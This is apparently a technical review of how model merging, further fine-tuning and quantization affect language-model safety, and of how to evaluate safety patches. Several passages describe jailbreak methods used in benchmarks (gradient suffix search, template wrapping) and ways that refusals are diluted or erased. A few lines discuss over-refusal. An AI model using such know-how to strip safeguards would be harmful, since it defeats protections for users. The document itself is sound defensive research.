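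| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task delta | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Safety delta | −0.6 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Task delta, trimmed | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Safety delta, trimmed | −0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Merged delta | 0.8 | 0 | 0.35 |

The merge keeps the task's full change to the first weight and loses the safety change there. If that weight matters to refusals, the merged model has lost part of its safety training, even though the merge included the safety delta.

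When two deltas conflict at a weight, the merge keeps the entry that is larger in magnitude, as *SimMerge* (2026) writes the rule. The outcome therefore depends on how the developer scaled the deltas beforehand. If the safety delta were 1.5 times as long, its first entry would be −0.9, and the merge would keep it instead of the task's entry. The size of an entry is only a rough guide to how much a behaviour depends on it. A short safety delta, such as EnchTable's patch at a tenth of the length of the customer's delta, would probably have its entries dropped in most of these conflicts.

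Trimming keeps unimportant changes in one model from diluting important changes in another. If one model depends on a change of 0.8 to a weight, and the same weight has drifted by an unimportant 0.02 in another model, averaging gives 0.41 and roughly halves the important change. Yadav and colleagues found that keeping only the largest 20% of each delta hardly affected average performance across eleven tasks. Among the remaining entries, they found sign conflicts even when merging just two models, and more as they added models.

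The table shows average accuracy in percent for a language model and a vision model, each merged from several single-task versions. Yadav and colleagues tuned plain addition and TIES on validation data.

| Method | T5-Large | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuned models | 88.8 | 94.2 |
| One model trained on all tasks | 88.1 | 93.5 |
| Averaging | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Plain addition | 73.3 | 84.5 |
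| TIES | 76.9 | 86.0 |

TIES generally performs better than plain addition, but most of the gap to a jointly trained model remains. On the smaller T5-Base without validation data, however, TIES scored lower than plain addition (69.7% against 73.2%).

### DARE: drop at random and rescale

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reduces collisions by randomly removing entries from each delta before the merge. Its method, DARE, sets each entry to zero with probability $p$ and divides the rest by $1-p$. With $p = 0.9$, an entry of 0.002 becomes 0 nine times out of ten and 0.02 the rest of the time, so its average is still 0.002. After this step, two deltas both change a given weight only 1% of the time. The developer can then merge them by plain addition, TIES or another method.

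The method works because a layer's output sums many products of weights and inputs. If the delta changes one output by $\Delta h = \sum_j \Delta w_j x_j$, the expected change after dropping and rescaling is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\hat{h}] = (1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{1-p}\cdot\Delta h = \Delta h$$

A correct average isn't enough by itself, since any single draw can miss it. The variance of the new change is

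$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j(\Delta w_jx_j)^2$$

which is 9 times the sum at $p = 0.9$ and 99 times at $p = 0.99$. The errors stay tolerable only if the delta's entries are small. Yu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning usually changes weights by less than 0.002, and that DARE could then remove 90% of a delta with little loss. Larger models tolerated higher drop rates, up to 99% at 70 billion weights. Without the rescaling, dropping just 30% or 40% noticeably hurt performance.

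After further pre-training, weight changes can reach about 0.03, and DARE no longer works. Its random error grows in proportion to the size of the changes, so the error would be about 15 times as large. A provider should therefore check how much the weights of a customer's model have changed before using DARE on it.

*A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) argues that random dropping is sufficient but not necessary. According to the paper, the edit must be random with respect to the products of delta entries and error gradients.

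Yu and colleagues tested their merged chat models on following instructions, mathematics and programming, but not on refusals. DARE treats every entry alike, so it can't protect the ones that refusals depend on. However, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that combining DARE with RESTA made RESTA's repairs slightly safer.

### Why LoRA factors should not be averaged separately

LoRA stores a delta as a product, and this creates a trap for anyone who merges adapters. The average of two adapters' weight changes is

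$$\tfrac{1}{2}(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2)$$

It is tempting to average the two $B$ matrices and the two $A$ matrices instead, because the result is still a small adapter of the same rank. But multiplying it out gives

$$\frac{B_1+B_2}{2}\cdot\frac{A_1+A_2}{2} = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1\big)$$

The two wanted terms are half as large as they should be. The two cross terms, $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$, combine one adapter's input matrix with the other's output matrix. Neither training run produced these combinations, and no one has tested them.

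For example, let a safety adapter of rank 1 read only the first input and write only to the first output, while a task adapter reads the second input and writes to the second output:

$$B_1A_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad B_2A_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The correct average is on the left, and averaging the factors gives the matrix on the right:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.25\\0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

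The task's input now affects the safety output as much as the safety input does. The error can be even worse. Flipping the sign of both factors leaves an adapter unchanged, because $(-B)(-A) = BA$, but averaging the original factors with the flipped ones gives zero.

The remedy is to compute each product first and then merge the full deltas. A developer who wants to keep a separate adapter can instead place the two $B$ matrices side by side and stack the two $A$ matrices:

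$$\begin{pmatrix}B_1 & B_2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}A_1\\A_2\end{pmatrix} = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$$

This gives the exact sum at the cost of adding the two ranks together.

### When one of the merged models is unsafe

TIES and DARE address the loss of skills, and their designers did not measure safety. Hammoud and colleagues did in 2024, in a paper subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch". They found that a single misaligned expert can dominate the merged model's safety, according to *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025). Toxicity and jailbreak success rose while perplexity and task scores barely changed, so a developer who tested only skills would have missed the damage.

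Hammoud and colleagues generated synthetic safety data and used it in merging methods whose settings are already tuned on data, so that safety counts as one of the skills to preserve. How well this works depends on which harmful requests the synthetic data covers.

Deltas that look safe alone can be unsafe together, so removing the obviously bad model isn't always enough. *LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) merged the chat model WizardLM-13B with a programming model by plain addition. The parents complied with 28.3% and 15.5% of harmful requests from HarmBench, and the merged model complied with 37.0%. Developers must therefore test the merged model itself.

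### LED-Merging: leaving contested weights alone

*LED-Merging* blames the damage on choosing weights by the size of their changes, as TIES does. It uses three other steps.

1. Score each weight by multiplying it by its error gradient on examples of a skill, taking the absolute value and averaging over the examples. The score estimates how much the error would change if the weight were zero. Do this in both the pre-trained model and the expert.
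2. For each skill, select the weights that score highly in both models.
3. Discard every weight that more than one skill has selected. Add each expert's delta only at the weights that remain.

In the three-weight example, suppose LED-Merging selects weights 1 and 3 for the task and weights 1 and 2 for safety. Because weight 1 is in both sets, LED-Merging discards both changes to it and leaves it at its pre-trained value, so the merged change is $(0, 0.05, 0.3)$. TIES would keep the larger change to weight 1.

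The table shows merges of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which supplies the refusals, with a mathematics expert model and a programming expert model. The HarmBench and SORRY-Bench columns give attack success rates, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and MBPP tests programming. Model Stock is another general merging method. All figures are percentages.

| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
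| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 21.5 | 18.7 | 81.1 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics expert | 42.0 | 50.6 | 79.0 | – |
| Programming expert | 61.3 | 90.4 | – | 33.6 |
| All three, plain addition | 32.0 | 38.4 | 13.1 | 21.8 |
| All three, TIES | 41.3 | 46.4 | 53.0 | 50.2 |
| All three, Model Stock | 23.3 | 17.8 | 52.9 | 47.8 |
| All three, LED-Merging | 20.8 | 10.4 | 52.4 | 44.6 |

LED-Merging gave the safest merged model. TIES kept the skills about as well, but its merged model had nearly twice the chat model's attack success rate on HarmBench. This fits the worked example, in which TIES kept the task's change and dropped the safety change.

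The claims about utility are much weaker. The abstract says that LED-Merging preserves 95% of utility and gives 52.39% on GSM8K as its example, but that is only about two-thirds of what the chat model and the mathematics expert each scored (about 80%). On MATH, a harder test, the merged model scored 15.1%, against 24.6% for the chat model and 36.7% for the expert. The unmodified chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would have been a better choice for safe mathematics. Programming scores improved, although the chat model's 1.0% on MBPP is so low that the scoring program probably couldn't parse its answers.

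An experiment on Mistral-7B shows the trade-off between safety and mathematical skill. Without the third step, the merged model solved 72.9% of GSM8K problems and complied with 63.0% of HarmBench requests. With it, the model solved 50.3% and complied with 16.0%. The chat model used in the merge scored 50.2% on GSM8K, so discarding the contested weights had removed the gain from the mathematics expert.

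The same merge was far safer than either parent. The chat model complied with 54.8% of the requests and the mathematics expert with 46.0%. A merged model can improve that much just by refusing more often, and the experiments do not test for over-refusal. Ma, Liu and colleagues point out that a merged model can look safe because it has stopped following instructions, and they exclude such models from the safety comparison.

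They also measured how much the most important 20% of weights for safety overlap with those for mathematics or programming in the Llama models. The overlap was substantial in most layers and greater in the attention weights than in the others. This agrees better with Ponkshe and colleagues, who found safety and mathematics entangled, than with the claim that safety has its own sparse set of weights.

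### Adding an alignment delta to a domain expert

Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, got good results without selecting any weights. Their method, MergeAlign, adds the full deltas of a domain expert and an aligned chat model to the pre-trained model they share:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \tau_{\text{domain}} + \tau_{\text{aligned}}$$

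Since $\theta_0 + \tau_{\text{domain}}$ is the domain expert, this method is the chat vector of Huang and colleagues, applied to medicine and finance instead of Chinese. The experts were versions of Llama-3-8B, and the alignment delta came from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Thakkar and colleagues compared the merge with training the medical expert on human preferences using a method called ORPO. They tried two public datasets and trained either a LoRA or all the weights. The table gives the average score on medical tests and the percentage of safe answers to 3,021 prompts from BeaverTails.

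| Version of the medical model | Medicine | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO with LoRA, HH-RLHF data | 59.8 | 81.5 |
| ORPO with LoRA, Safe-RLHF data | 60.3 | 86.1 |
| ORPO on all weights, HH-RLHF data | 58.6 | 89.6 |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 99.7 |

MergeAlign did better on both measures. But the alignment delta contains all of Meta's post-training, so this is not a clean comparison of merging with training. It shows that reusing a large company's safety training can beat a short training run on public data. Thakkar and colleagues note that they tried only one aligned Llama model, which already scored close to perfect on these tests, so a weaker one might contribute less. The safety tests count safe answers, so they would not detect over-refusal.

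Thakkar and colleagues also tried interpolating between the full weights of the two models, which gave similar domain scores but about 10% less safety. They suggest interference as the cause, but a simpler explanation is the coefficient. The interpolated model was about equally far from both parents, so it probably contained only about half of the alignment delta, whereas MergeAlign adds all of it.

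The method did not always work. With Qwen2.5 models, it made a programming expert safer with little loss of performance, but merging a mathematics expert with the chat model made both safety and mathematics worse. Applying DARE first, with half the entries dropped, generally improved the merges but did not fix the problem with mathematics. Thakkar and colleagues suspect that reasoning is unusually sensitive to changes in the weights.

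### How much of the alignment delta has to survive

Evidence on partial alignment deltas comes from Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*. They were interested in a side effect of alignment training, the loss of calibration. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 80%. To measure this, they sort answers into bands by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

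$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(b) - \text{confidence}(b)\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in band $b$ and $n$ is the total. An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.5 means the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by 50 percentage points on average.

They merged each pre-trained model with its aligned version, with a share $\lambda$ coming from the aligned version. The table shows results for Gemma-3-12B. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and IFEval tests whether the model follows explicit instructions. The last column is a safety score on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, where higher is better. Accuracy and safety are in percent.

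| $\lambda$ | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pre-trained) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 1 (aligned) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

Alignment training lowered accuracy by less than three points but made the model badly overconfident. Most utility tests for safety patches measure only accuracy, so they could miss a similar change. But this delta covers all the post-training, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the overconfidence came from safety training.

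A merge halfway between the two parent models cut calibration error by half and was more accurate than either parent. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier found such gains in several model families, and the gains were larger and more consistent in larger models.

The last column matters most for merging safety with other skills. At $\lambda = 0.9$, the model followed instructions almost as well as the aligned one but had lost about 65% of the safety gain, and at 0.5 it had lost all of it. Qwen2.5-7B's safety score similarly fell from 82.8% when fully aligned to 58.1% at $\lambda = 0.9$. All nine Qwen mixtures scored slightly below the pre-trained parent's 60.3%, although Hu, Minixhofer and Collier say that no merged model was less safe than its parent.

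A merge that multiplies every delta by 0.4 could therefore keep useful skills but lose most of its safety. ToxiGen tests for hateful text rather than compliance with harmful requests, so refusals may fade at a different rate. Halving the chat vector's coefficient caused a similar loss of safety in one Chinese model.

Giving the alignment delta a coefficient above 1 does not solve the problem. In one test, raising the coefficient from 1.1 to 2 reduced the IFEval score from 75.4% to 10.3% and accuracy on the hardest MATH problems from 55.1% to 0.6%.

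### AlignMerge: a limit on lost alignment

If safety is so easily diluted, a merging method could treat it as a limit to respect rather than one more skill to average. Roy and colleagues take this approach in AlignMerge. They start from an aligned model $\theta_{\text{IT}}$ instead of a pre-trained one, and look for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\sum_k \lambda_k\lVert\delta - \Delta_k\rVert_G^2 \;+\; \lambda_{\text{align}}\lVert P_A\delta\rVert_{F_A}^2 \;+\; \lambda_{\text{bud}}\big[\max\{0,\; a_{\min} - a(\theta_{\text{IT}}+\delta)\}\big]^2$$

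Here $\Delta_k$ is the delta from the aligned model to expert $k$. The first term keeps the merged model close to the experts. The second term penalises movement in a set of directions that matter to alignment, and $P_A$ is the projection onto those directions. The third term applies only when $a$, a measure of alignment, falls below a chosen minimum.

The matrices $G$ and $F_A$ are Fisher matrices, which measure how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a small change in each direction. Roy and colleagues give a two-direction example where the matrix has 9 and 1 on its diagonal. The penalty is then 9 for a change of $(1, 0)$ and 1 for an equally long change of $(0, 1)$.

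The effect is to shrink a delta, as CSULoRA does, rather than delete part of it. Take one expert and a single alignment direction, and ignore the third term. If $g$ and $f$ are the two Fisher values, the best change is

$$\delta = \frac{g}{g + \lambda_{\text{align}}f}\,\Delta$$

With $g = 1$ and $\lambda_{\text{align}}f = 4$, the merged model gets a fifth of the expert's change. If the direction has no effect on alignment, $f$ is 0 and the merged model gets all of the expert's change. SafeMERGE and SubSafe-Merge also treat different parts of a delta differently, but neither limits the total alignment the model may lose.

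Roy and colleagues tested AlignMerge on five model families, including Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2. They report that it produced better alignment and less toxicity than TIES or SafeMERGE, with utility at least equal to the best expert's. The merged models moved much further along the alignment directions when the second term was removed, and their alignment often fell below the minimum without the third.

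The measure $a$ is the Alignment Quality Index, which scores how cleanly a model's activations separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. AlignMerge optimises that index, so its improvement there is weaker evidence than the toxicity results. A model that still recognises harmful requests but no longer refuses them might also keep a good score, because the index doesn't measure refusal. However, Roy and colleagues cite earlier work in which the index fell when fine-tuning weakened safety.

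AlignMerge also assumes that alignment depends on a limited set of directions. If safety and mathematics share those directions, the penalty will shrink both.

### Merging compared with training on mixed data

A developer who has all the training data could train one model on the mixture instead of merging. In tests by Yadav and colleagues, this joint training beat every merge by a wide margin. For safety, however, merging can work better than joint training.

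In 2024, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues compared merging models with mixing training data for multilingual models. Merging separate models trained on safety data and general-purpose data improved general performance by up to 8% and safety by up to 10%, compared with training on a mixture of the two. They also merged models trained on one language each, which raised general performance by 4% and reduced harmful output by 7% across languages. The developer controls all the models in such a merge, and they come from the same starting model, which is a much easier case than merging with an expert model that someone else trained.

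MergeBench, a 2025 benchmark, covers a wider range of methods, testing eight on Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights. It measures safety alongside mathematics, programming, instruction following and multilingual understanding. Merging tended to work better on stronger base models, and both tuning the merging coefficients and making the deltas sparser preserved more of the pre-trained knowledge. Joint training still did better than merging on the skills the experts were trained for.

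Cohere also used merging to build a commercial model, Command A. Its 2025 report describes training separate experts for areas such as programming, mathematics and safety, then merging their weights into one model. Cohere repeated this with a further set of experts after reinforcement learning. This approach lets teams work in parallel, so the safety team can retrain its expert without waiting for the others. But Cohere then trained the merged model further on human preferences, so we can't attribute the released model's safety to merging alone. The final training could have repaired refusals that the merge had weakened, and a developer who merges downloaded experts may not have the resources to do the same.

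## Measuring whether a patch worked

A developer who claims that a patch restored safety without harming the model in other ways needs at least five kinds of results. Studies of patches usually report attack success and a task or exam score. Many leave out over-refusal, and hardly any check whether the repair lasts.

| What to measure | Compare the patched model with |
|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | the customer's model and the aligned original |
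| Refusal of harmless requests | the customer's model and the aligned original |
| The customer's task | the customer's model |
| General ability | the customer's model and the aligned original |
| Safety after more fine-tuning or compression | the aligned original after the same treatment |

Whether a patch appears to have worked can depend on which requests are tested and which model is used as the baseline. *Safety Direction Adapter* compared four public models fine-tuned from Qwen3-1.7B with the aligned original. The fine-tuned models had almost the same average safety score as the original (64.7 out of 100, against 64.0), but they scored much lower for accepting harmless requests (26.3, against 46.4). Testing only harmful requests would have missed this drop. A provider that patched these models and compared them only with their unpatched versions could have reported no new over-refusal,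 although fine-tuning had already caused a lot of it.

The last row uses the aligned original as the baseline because fine-tuning also makes that model refuse less often. If the patched model's refusals drop no more than the original's, it has held up as well as anyone could expect.

### Over-refusal and general ability

Two methods can improve safety scores by similar amounts but differ widely in how they affect a model's other behaviour. On the same eight Llama-3.2-1B models, RESTA raised the safety score by 5.9 points and SafetyLock, which changes activations while the model runs, raised it by 5.8. But acceptance of harmless requests rose slightly with RESTA and fell from 30.0 to 16.2 with SafetyLock. SafetyLock also lowered the score for knowledge and reasoning from 7.3 to 1.1. Neither method's strength was tuned for these models, so a weaker setting of SafetyLock might have reduced these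 scores less.

Public over-refusal tests such as XSTest use harmless requests that sound dangerous. A provider should add similar requests from the customer's own field, because a model for hospitals might pass XSTest and still refuse questions about overdoses.

Evaluations of general ability also need scores by subject, not just an overall average. Li and colleagues report that TRACE's patch barely changed the aligned Llama model's overall MMLU score and left its humanities score unchanged, but lowered its score for science, technology and mathematics by 1.05 points. A drop that small may be chance, but the overall score would have hidden a larger one too.

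### SkillSafe-Bench

Most safety tests of patched and merged models are static. In August 2026, Ma and colleagues, who also proposed SubSafe-Merge, introduced SkillSafe-Bench to compare static tests with attacks on the same models. They merged each of two task vectors, one for mathematics and one from an uncensored model, into three aligned backbones. Using four merging methods and five coefficients from 0.2 to 1, they produced 120 merged models and tested each on 400 fixed harmful requests from HarmBench.

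On these fixed prompts, the four merging methods agreed to within 3.5 percentage points, so the result depended mainly on the task vector and the backbone. The uncensored vector made Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B less safe as the coefficient grew. The mathematics vector seemed to make both safer. Mistral-7B, which already complied with 48% of the requests, became less safe with either vector.

Ma and colleagues then attacked some of the models, using 50 of the 400 requests. One attack was a gradient search, which adds text to a request and adjusts it step by step to make the model more likely to comply. Another put each request into six public templates and kept the answer that looked least like a refusal. They added three backbones for these attacks. The table gives attack success rates in percent after merging with the mathematics vector at a coefficient of 0.6. For Llama, the template figure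 is the range for its mathematics merges.

| Backbone | Fixed prompts | Gradient search | Templates | Templates, before merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 28 | 70 | 76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 12 | 22–24 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 | 10 | 70 | 54 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 4 | 60 | 64 |
| Phi-4-mini | 14 | 32 | 14 | 16 |

On fixed prompts, the smaller Qwen merge and the Llama merge looked equally safe. Under templates, Qwen complied about three times as often as Llama. A gradient search with five times as many steps widened the gap, with Qwen at 40% and Llama at 12%. Mistral, by contrast, failed the fixed prompts so often that the gradient search added almost nothing.

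The merged Gemma model had the lowest rate of all six backbones on fixed prompts, but templates broke it 60% of the time. The fixed prompts had missed this weakness. Merging did not cause it, because the same templates broke the unmerged model 64% of the time.

A patch that restores the original model's safety also restores its weaknesses. SubSafe-Merge brought the attack success rate of an uncensored Qwen merge back down to 18% on fixed prompts, but attack templates still succeeded 76% of the time, the same rate as against the original aligned model.

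### What the gap does and doesn't show

Ma and colleagues expected merging to damage the deeper part of a model's safety training and leave its first refusals intact. They planned to report a general gap between static and adaptive tests only if it averaged more than 15 points. The gap was large for some backbones and near zero for others, so they reported the narrower result that safety on static tests doesn't predict robustness, and they acknowledge that this departs from their plan.

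The template attack isn't fully adaptive either. It uses the same six templates for every model, and only the choice of answer adapts. On the Qwen merge, two of the templates succeeded on 74% and 62% of requests when used alone, while the others succeeded on 6% to 14%. A static test that included those two would have revealed the Qwen merge's weakness, and probably Gemma's too. The easiest way to improve a safety test is therefore to add disguised requests to the fixed list. A search is still necessary, because an attacker can write templates that aren't on anyone's list.

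Which models look weak also depends on the attack. Gradient search rarely succeeded against Gemma, which templates broke easily, but it did better than templates against Phi-4-mini. Ma and colleagues class Phi-4-mini as robust because of the template result, which seems generous given that the search succeeded 32% of the time.

A low success rate can also mean that the attack worked badly. When Ma and colleagues repaired the uncensored merge by dropping whole layer updates, the gradient search succeeded on 24% of requests, half the rate for the original aligned model. Template attacks succeeded on 74%, about the same as for the original. Dropping the updates had probably just made the gradient search harder to run. A developer should use several kinds of attack and treat the highest success rate as a minimum estimate of the model's vulnerability.

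### When the judge is wrong

Every rate in the SkillSafe-Bench results depends on two automatic judges, the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard, which both had to label an answer unsafe. To check this rule, Ma and colleagues labelled 100 answers themselves and agreed with it on 84. Some agreement would happen by chance, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

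Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With $p_o = 0.84$ and $p_e \approx 0.53$, kappa is 0.66. The HarmBench classifier alone reached 0.78 and Llama Guard alone reached 0.42, so adding Llama Guard lowered the combined rule's agreement with people. Qwen and Llama ranked in the same order when the HarmBench classifier was used alone.

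Llama Guard erred towards labelling answers unsafe, which made its attack success rates 10 to 40 points higher than the other judge's. TRACE's main results for Llama rely on the same classifier, which may be why the unpatched models looked so much less safe in those results than in the second evaluation.

Judge error also explains most of the safety that the mathematics vector seemed to add. Much of the apparent gain was a drop in flagged answers to requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The two judges had counted 21% of the answers to these requests as successful attacks, but HarmBench's own check, which looks for verbatim copying, found none. Excluding the copyright requests widened the gap between static and adaptive results on Qwen's mathematics merges from 17 points to 25.

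Automatic judges can also undercount harmful answers. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their compressed copies. In one test on Qwen2.5-3B, the automatic judge found harmful content in 21% of answers, while human labellers found it in 38%. A length limit cut off many answers just as the model began to comply, and the judge tended to count only harmful content that had already appeared. Both methods showed that compression made this model less safe, but the rise was 6 points by the judge's labels and 19 points by the human labels.

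Such errors matter more when they differ before and after a patch. This can happen because a patch changes the style of the answers, and a judge may respond to the style. Kaya's check is practical for a small team. Both versions of the model get the same prompts, and a person labels every pair of answers on which the judge's verdicts differ, plus a random sample of the pairs on which they match. The person doesn't know which version wrote which answer. In Kaya's study, one person labelled 400 pairs.

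### How many prompts are enough

Even with a perfect judge, a rate measured on a few prompts is only an estimate. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ attacks succeed, a standard 95% interval for the true rate (the Wilson interval) is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The gradient search on the two mathematics merges succeeded on 6 of 50 requests for Llama and 14 of 50 for Qwen.

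| | Rate | 95% interval with 50 prompts | 95% interval if the rates held for 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama merge | 12% | 6–24% | 9–16% |
| Qwen merge | 28% | 17–42% | 24–33% |

With 50 prompts the intervals overlap, which can happen even when models differ in robustness. An exact test of 6 against 14 gives a p-value of about 0.08, so this comparison is suggestive at best. The case that Qwen is weaker depends on the same pattern appearing at other coefficients and under templates, where a difference of more than 40 points is far too large to be chance.

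Ma and colleagues stopped at 50 requests because the search took about 3.5 minutes per request, or three hours per model. Running 400 requests would have taken nearly a day per model.

A developer can get more out of 50 prompts by comparing results prompt by prompt. Qwen's mathematics merge had a rate of 10% on the fixed wording of the 50 requests and 28% under the search, and the intervals for these rates also overlap. But in the paired analysis, eight requests succeeded only under the search and none succeeded only without it. (The two rates imply a difference of nine, so one label seems to have changed between analyses.) If the search made no difference, each of the eight would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all eight going the same way is

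$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^8 \approx 0.008$$

The same method suits patches. An evaluator runs identical prompts with and without the patch, then counts how many answers became safe and how many became unsafe.

A perfect score needs the same caution. The search failed on all 50 requests against the unmerged Gemma model, but the confidence interval for its success rate still reaches 7%. That interval applies only to requests and attacks of the kind tested, and template attacks succeeded against the same model 64% of the time.

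### Does the repair survive more fine-tuning?

None of the safety-patch experiments described so far fine-tunes the patched model again and then repeats the safety test. TRACE's test with up to 30 passes over the customer's data comes closest, but Li and colleagues added the patch after all of that training. The test therefore doesn't show what happens if the customer later fine-tunes the patched model on more data.

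Indirect evidence suggests that later fine-tuning could undo a merged safety patch. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, fine-tuning on harmless data removed most refusals from a Llama model that had received extra safety training. In unlearning experiments, similar training sometimes restored forgotten content. A merged safety patch changes the same weights, and there is no obvious reason for its effects to last longer than those of safety training or unlearning.

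A simple, direct test of a patch's durability would be to fine-tune the patched model and the aligned original on the same harmless dataset, with several random seeds, and measure harmful compliance and over-refusal in both. A provider that runs all the fine-tuning itself can avoid relying on durability by keeping an unpatched copy of each customer's model, training that copy further and patching the result. Someone who publishes patched weights can't do this, so the test matters most for published models.

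### Does it survive compression?

People who run models on their own computers usually compress them first. Quantization, the most common method, rounds each weight to one of a few values. With four bits per weight there are sixteen values, and the file shrinks to about a quarter of its size.

Rounding could easily erase a patch. Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.08 and 0.07, so that sixteen evenly spaced values are 0.01 apart. If a patch changes a weight from 0.031 to 0.033, both round to 0.03 and the change disappears. If it changes a weight from 0.034 to 0.036, the rounded weight goes from 0.03 to 0.04, five times the intended change. These errors partly cancel when a layer adds up thousands of products, but ordinary fine-tuning usually changes weights by less than 0.002, so the changes in a small patch may be much smaller than the rounding step.

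Experiments on ordinary chat models show that compression can weaken refusals without any visible loss of quality. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 45 compressed versions of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine of them, text quality stayed within two points of the original's or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The worst was a four-bit version of a Llama model with 1 billion weights, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points while its refusal rate fell by 68 points. A second language-model judge agreed with the first on about 90% of answers and confirmed all nine cases, but no human labels support them.

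Seven of the nine came from two widely used four-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ. Q4_K_M, also a four-bit format, changed the judged refusal rate by less than three points in all six models, and Kaya found no shift in the two models tested with it. The number of bits is therefore a poor predictor of the risk.

The direction of the change varies as well. Kaya's standard four-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of disguised harmful requests, compared with 45.0% for the original. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so the drop was not purely a gain in safety. To find the cause, Kaya added errors of the same size to the original weights in a shuffled or random pattern, which had almost no effect on average. Adding half of the real rounding error lowered compliance by 5.8 points, and reversing its sign reversed the estimated effect. The behaviour therefore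 depends on which weights the rounding moves and in which direction, so a developer can't predict it from the size of the error.

Kaya's eight-bit copies served as a control. In one test, the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes went both ways and left the overall rate about the same. Comparing a few answers before and after compression will therefore turn up some changes whether or not the model has become less safe.

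Quantization can affect bias as well as refusals. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that after quantization to three bits, models gave biased answers to 6% to 21% of the test items they had previously answered without bias, and that standard quality measures did not detect the change.

None of these three studies compresses a model that already contains a safety patch, so the effect of compression on patches is still an inference. *Q-resafe* (2025) instead proposes a safety patch for models that have already been quantized. An operator could also keep a safety LoRA separate and store it at full precision, which protects the patch from rounding, but the backbone it was made for would still be rounded. In either case, the version to test is the compressed one that people will use.

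### Larger models and other kinds of behaviour

Most of the evidence comes from open models with 1 to 14 billion weights. The few larger tests include *Safety Direction Adapter* at 27 billion weights, the adapters that Arazzi and colleagues translated for base models of up to 72 billion, and Zhang and colleagues' repair of GPT-4.1, which used further training instead of a reusable patch. TRACE has the best results for a merged patch, but it was tested only on models of up to 9 billion weights.

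The tests are also narrow, since most use a single request in English. Ma and colleagues tried an attack that escalates over a conversation, but the attacker was a model with only 3 billion weights. It succeeded on 20% of requests to the aligned Qwen model, compared with 76% for templates, so the result is weak evidence of what a skilled person could do over ten turns.

Nearly all the safety tests measure whether the model refuses harmful requests or avoids toxic text. None of the patch experiments described here tests for deception, meaning a model knowingly misleading the person it is working for. The closest is Noël's edit against sycophancy.

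A good refusal score can't replace the missing honesty test. A judge can usually recognise a refusal from the answer alone, but to recognise a lie it also needs evidence of what the model would say in another setting, such as when the same question is asked neutrally or when there is no incentive to answer falsely. Training data made up of harmful questions and refusals contains no such comparisons, so there is little reason to expect patches trained on it to make a model more honest.
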